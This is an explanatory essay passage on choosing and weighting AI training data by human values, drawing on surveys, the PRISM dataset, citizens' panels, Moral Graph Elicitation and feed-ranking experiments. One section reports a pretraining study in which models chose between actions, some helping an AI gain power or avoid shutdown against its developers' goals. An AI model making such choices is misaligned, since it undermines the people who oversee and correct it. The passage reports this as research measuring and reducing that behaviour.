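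Heavy posters aren't always the most toxic users. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) found that 3.1 percent of commenting accounts had posted a toxic comment, though 55 percent of accounts had taken part in a thread containing one. It also found that how much an account posted was almost unrelated to its toxicity. On Wikipedia, the most active users were less toxic than others, according to *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (2024). Giving heavy posters less weight would therefore have different effects on different sites.

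### Whose opinions models express

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues put questions from a survey panel of Americans to models and compared the models' answers with the public's. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) recounts their finding that models over-represented some demographic groups and under-represented others.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, applied Santurkar and colleagues' measure to 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. For each question, the score is

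1 − W/(N − 1)

Here N is the number of answer options, and W is the average number of steps each response would have to move along the answer scale to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose the public divides 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four options, and the model divides 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent. W is then 0.6 and the score is 0.80, so the score can look high even when the disagreement is large.

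GPT-5, the best of the tested models, averaged 0.86 across countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States but 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. Asking in the local language usually raised scores. For China, the average across models rose from 0.81 to 0.84 when the questions were in Chinese, and to 0.88 when the prompt also assigned a Chinese persona and included real survey results as examples. Part of the gap therefore comes from the models' default answers rather than a lack of ability.

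These were finished chatbots, so their scores don't show how much influence came from the corpus and how much from post-training. The method also has weaknesses. *Speak vs. Know* cites studies in which models' opinions depended heavily on how researchers asked, and examines cases where a model's stated probabilities differ from those it assigns to the answers internally.

A model can also match a group's average opinion and still miss the disagreements within it. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* that all the models they tested tended to attribute a single view to everyone in a demographic group.

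### Disagreement across and within countries

People also disagree about what a good answer is. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, often about the participants' values or controversies in their communities. Participants largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. Their ratings for the importance of alignment with their own values averaged only 54 and varied widely.

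Models ranked differently depending on who rated them. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, because random samples of 100 people also reordered the top models. But even within the United States, no model's answers were preferred more than half the time. Americans who saw the most popular model's answer beside three others preferred it 45 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

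Kirk and colleagues also simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100, but their choices were worse for people who weren't white. A corpus that represents groups in proportion to their population can have a similar fault, because a group that makes up 1 percent of the population gets 1 percent of the text, which may be too little for a model to learn what the group's members disagree about.

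All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the models date from 2023. The specific rankings are out of date, but people probably still disagree.

### Asking people what they endorse

Surveys are the cheapest way to ask people what they value. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the public description of the behavior it wants. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response to disagreements.

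Survey answers can be quick reactions to situations people have never thought through. In PRISM, the qualities people called important beforehand were only weakly related to the reasons they gave for preferring one model's answers. Stated preferences can also be partisan. When Milli and colleagues tested a feed based on readers' stated preferences, it removed attacks on the reader's own side but kept attacks on opponents.

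Deliberative panels, also called citizens' assemblies, give people more time and information. Organizers select members who mirror the population, and the members hear and question evidence, debate, and make recommendations. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a British panel that met 36 times over two years, including eight full days, for a total of more than 100 hours per member. The panel saw the modeled consequences of its earlier choices before it settled on a final scenario. A panel on training data could similarly compare answers from small models trained on different mixes of text.

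Panels have their own problems. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes assemblies for decisions about data, notes that some members drop out and that authorities don't always have to follow the result. Organizers also influence the outcome when they choose speakers and questions. AI could make larger panels affordable by summarizing thousands of contributions, but *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that such summaries under-represent minority views and depend on the order of the input.

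*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to turn public input into principles for training a model, in which participants propose statements and vote on one another's. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman object that popular statements, such as "The AI should be fun," are often too vague to guide a model. They propose asking about the values behind people's opinions instead.

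Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, works in three steps:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what a model should consider when it answers a difficult question, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made and what they paid attention to. It then writes a "values card," which the person can edit.
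2. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
3. When a majority says yes, the program draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. It then ranks the values with PageRank, so a value rises if it improves on others that also rank highly.

In a trial with 500 Americans, 97 percent arrived at a values card, with a median time of 15 minutes. The trial produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their own value had a fair place in the graph. On abortion, the value that women with relevant experience mentioned most often rose to the top, although the researchers hadn't given these women extra votes, but it didn't rise when the researchers counted direct votes.

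Those are good results for such a divisive subject, but the stories may have helped produce them. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants. The graph contained only one small cycle, a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the one before it. That suggests participants agreed, but it could also reflect consistency in the stories. Showing some people the same change in reverse would help distinguish these explanations. The trial also covered only three questions and one country, and it didn't include training a model.

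A successor paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), extends the approach to institutions. A model that serves people's values may do little good if the company that deploys it profits from something else.

### From elicited values to pretraining data

No developer appears to have used a representative survey or panel to choose pretraining text. Klingefjord and colleagues note that almost all such proposals, including their own, rely on post-training. One obstacle is that these methods collect people's views on how a model should behave. A values card can describe what a chatbot should consider when someone asks for advice, but it doesn't determine whether a web page belongs in a corpus.

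Some researchers want to extend the idea to pretraining. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that the data should reflect people's aspirations instead of the web's statistical average. They suggest including more text from different ethical traditions and building filters that can distinguish politeness from moral depth. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes a more specific procedure, in which a program places each document on a map of basic human values, keeps documents close to a target and reduces the share of those whose values oppose it. The procedure is reserved for cases where methods that need fewer resources have failed.

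The best experimental evidence concerns values the researchers chose themselves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1 percent of the training data was artificial text in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They asked each model to choose between two actions, one of which might help an AI gain power or avoid being shut down at the expense of its developers' goals.

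| Pretraining text | Harmful choices after pretraining | On situations absent from the added text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus examples of good behavior | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, but the test covered only how models predict an AI assistant will behave. It doesn't show that a small amount of added text could change the views a model expresses on politics or family life.

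### Ranking by agreement across groups

Platforms could also change what they reward, which might make later curation easier. One proposal, called bridging, is to rank posts by approval from people who usually disagree. Community Notes, X's system of user-written fact-checks, uses a statistical version of this idea.

Suppose 700 people from one political camp and 300 from another rate two notes. Note A gets approval from 90 percent of the larger camp and 10 percent of the smaller one, for a total of 660 approvals. Note B gets approval from 60 percent of each camp, for a total of 600. Note A ranks first by total approvals, but note B ranks first if each note is scored by its approval rate in whichever camp likes it less, with 60 percent to note A's 10 percent.

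In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. A browser extension altered the feeds of randomly chosen participants for up to six months, and 9,386 people remained in the analysis. Some rankings promoted curiosity, compassion or reasoning. Others added reliable news, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

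On average, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler toward their own. People spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The ranking most similar to Community Notes promoted posts predicted to appeal to both parties, and it did not significantly reduce polarization by itself.

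In an earlier experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which the paper cites, showing people fewer hostile political posts on X for ten days reduced the gap by 2.1 points. The two results make a small effect on attitudes fairly credible.

Neither result shows that writers changed what they wrote. Stray, Baker and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments from participants, but their main findings concern attitudes, experiences and time spent. The extension changed what participants read but not how their own posts were ranked for others, so it gave them no new reason to write differently to attract readers. The researchers expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, because creators would then have a reason to adapt, but they couldn't test this.

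Until writers adapt, a crawler would copy mostly the same text as before. A developer could still use approval across groups as a signal for choosing training data. That signal would probably favor clear, civil explanations, but it could also favor empty statements that nobody minds. It would also count against a correct view that only one side accepts.

Platforms could also let users choose what their feeds promote. Chan and colleagues mention a tool that re-ranks posts by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Users choose these settings before they see a particular post, so the settings may reflect their considered values better than clicks do.

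### Objections to curating for values

Critics can argue that "considered values" are just the curator's own preferences, since somebody has to write the panel's briefing, train the filter and decide what counts as moral depth. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, show that adding a value can take little data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 AI-written documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 percent on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs, although that model saw far fewer relevant tokens. The documents presented animal welfare as something competent institutions consider and contained no instruction to care about animals. This makes the value harder for an outsider to notice and dispute.

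Defenders of curation reply that leaving the web as it is also favors whoever posts most and whatever gets past the filters. Laukkonen and colleagues take the danger of paternalism seriously and want users and communities to choose their own goals. Such choice works better for a chatbot's settings than for a corpus that everyone shares. A developer can at least publish its filtering criteria, let a randomly selected panel challenge them, and release samples of what the filter removed. The critics are right to demand these steps, but uncurated text still isn't neutral.

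Another objection is that anger and popular speech express real values. People often get angry because someone has treated them unfairly, and a corpus of calm writing could leave out those with the most to complain about. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) also found that toxicity was spread across many users with low or moderate levels of it, rather than confined to a fringe. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) concludes from similar evidence that removing toxic tweets changes the overall makeup of public discussion.

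This is a strong argument against filtering by tone, but a weaker one against limiting how much any one person contributes. In the town, an AI developer could keep the angriest post from each of the 50 opponents and drop hundreds of near-repeats, and the model would still learn that the opponents are furious and why.

Models also need to know the world as it is. A model that has read only considerate arguments may fail to predict an election or explain why a neighbor is upset. But a developer can add text without removing any. Tice and colleagues' best model kept the negative discussion of AI, and its average score on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. So this is mainly an objection to deleting unwanted text, or to giving it so little weight in training that a model barely learns what it contains.

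Post-training may be a better place than the corpus to instill values. A company can revise a short public document and retrain a chatbot much faster than it can rebuild a corpus. *VAL-Bench* (2025) calls it impractical to clean up to 36 trillion tokens so that they express one consistent set of values. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on example answers generally establishes a model's values, and that later training on preferences rarely changes them. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, the advantage from the animal-welfare documents disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

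The best reply comes from Tice and colleagues, who gave all their models the same post-training, with more than 2 million conversations. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model pretrained with good examples still made harmful choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. This value may have lasted when compassion for animals didn't because Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of text, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh added about 5 million. But the post-training focused on other dangers, such as requests for harmful information, and post-training aimed at these harmful choices might have closed the gap.

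Pretraining can therefore influence values that post-training doesn't address, but it's poorly suited to conclusions that people may want to revise. In the town's case, a developer could pretrain on the arguments of every side, with a limit on how much the 50 opponents contribute. The developer could then add the panel's preference for loading bays during post-training, where the town can change it if the bays turn out to be in the wrong place.
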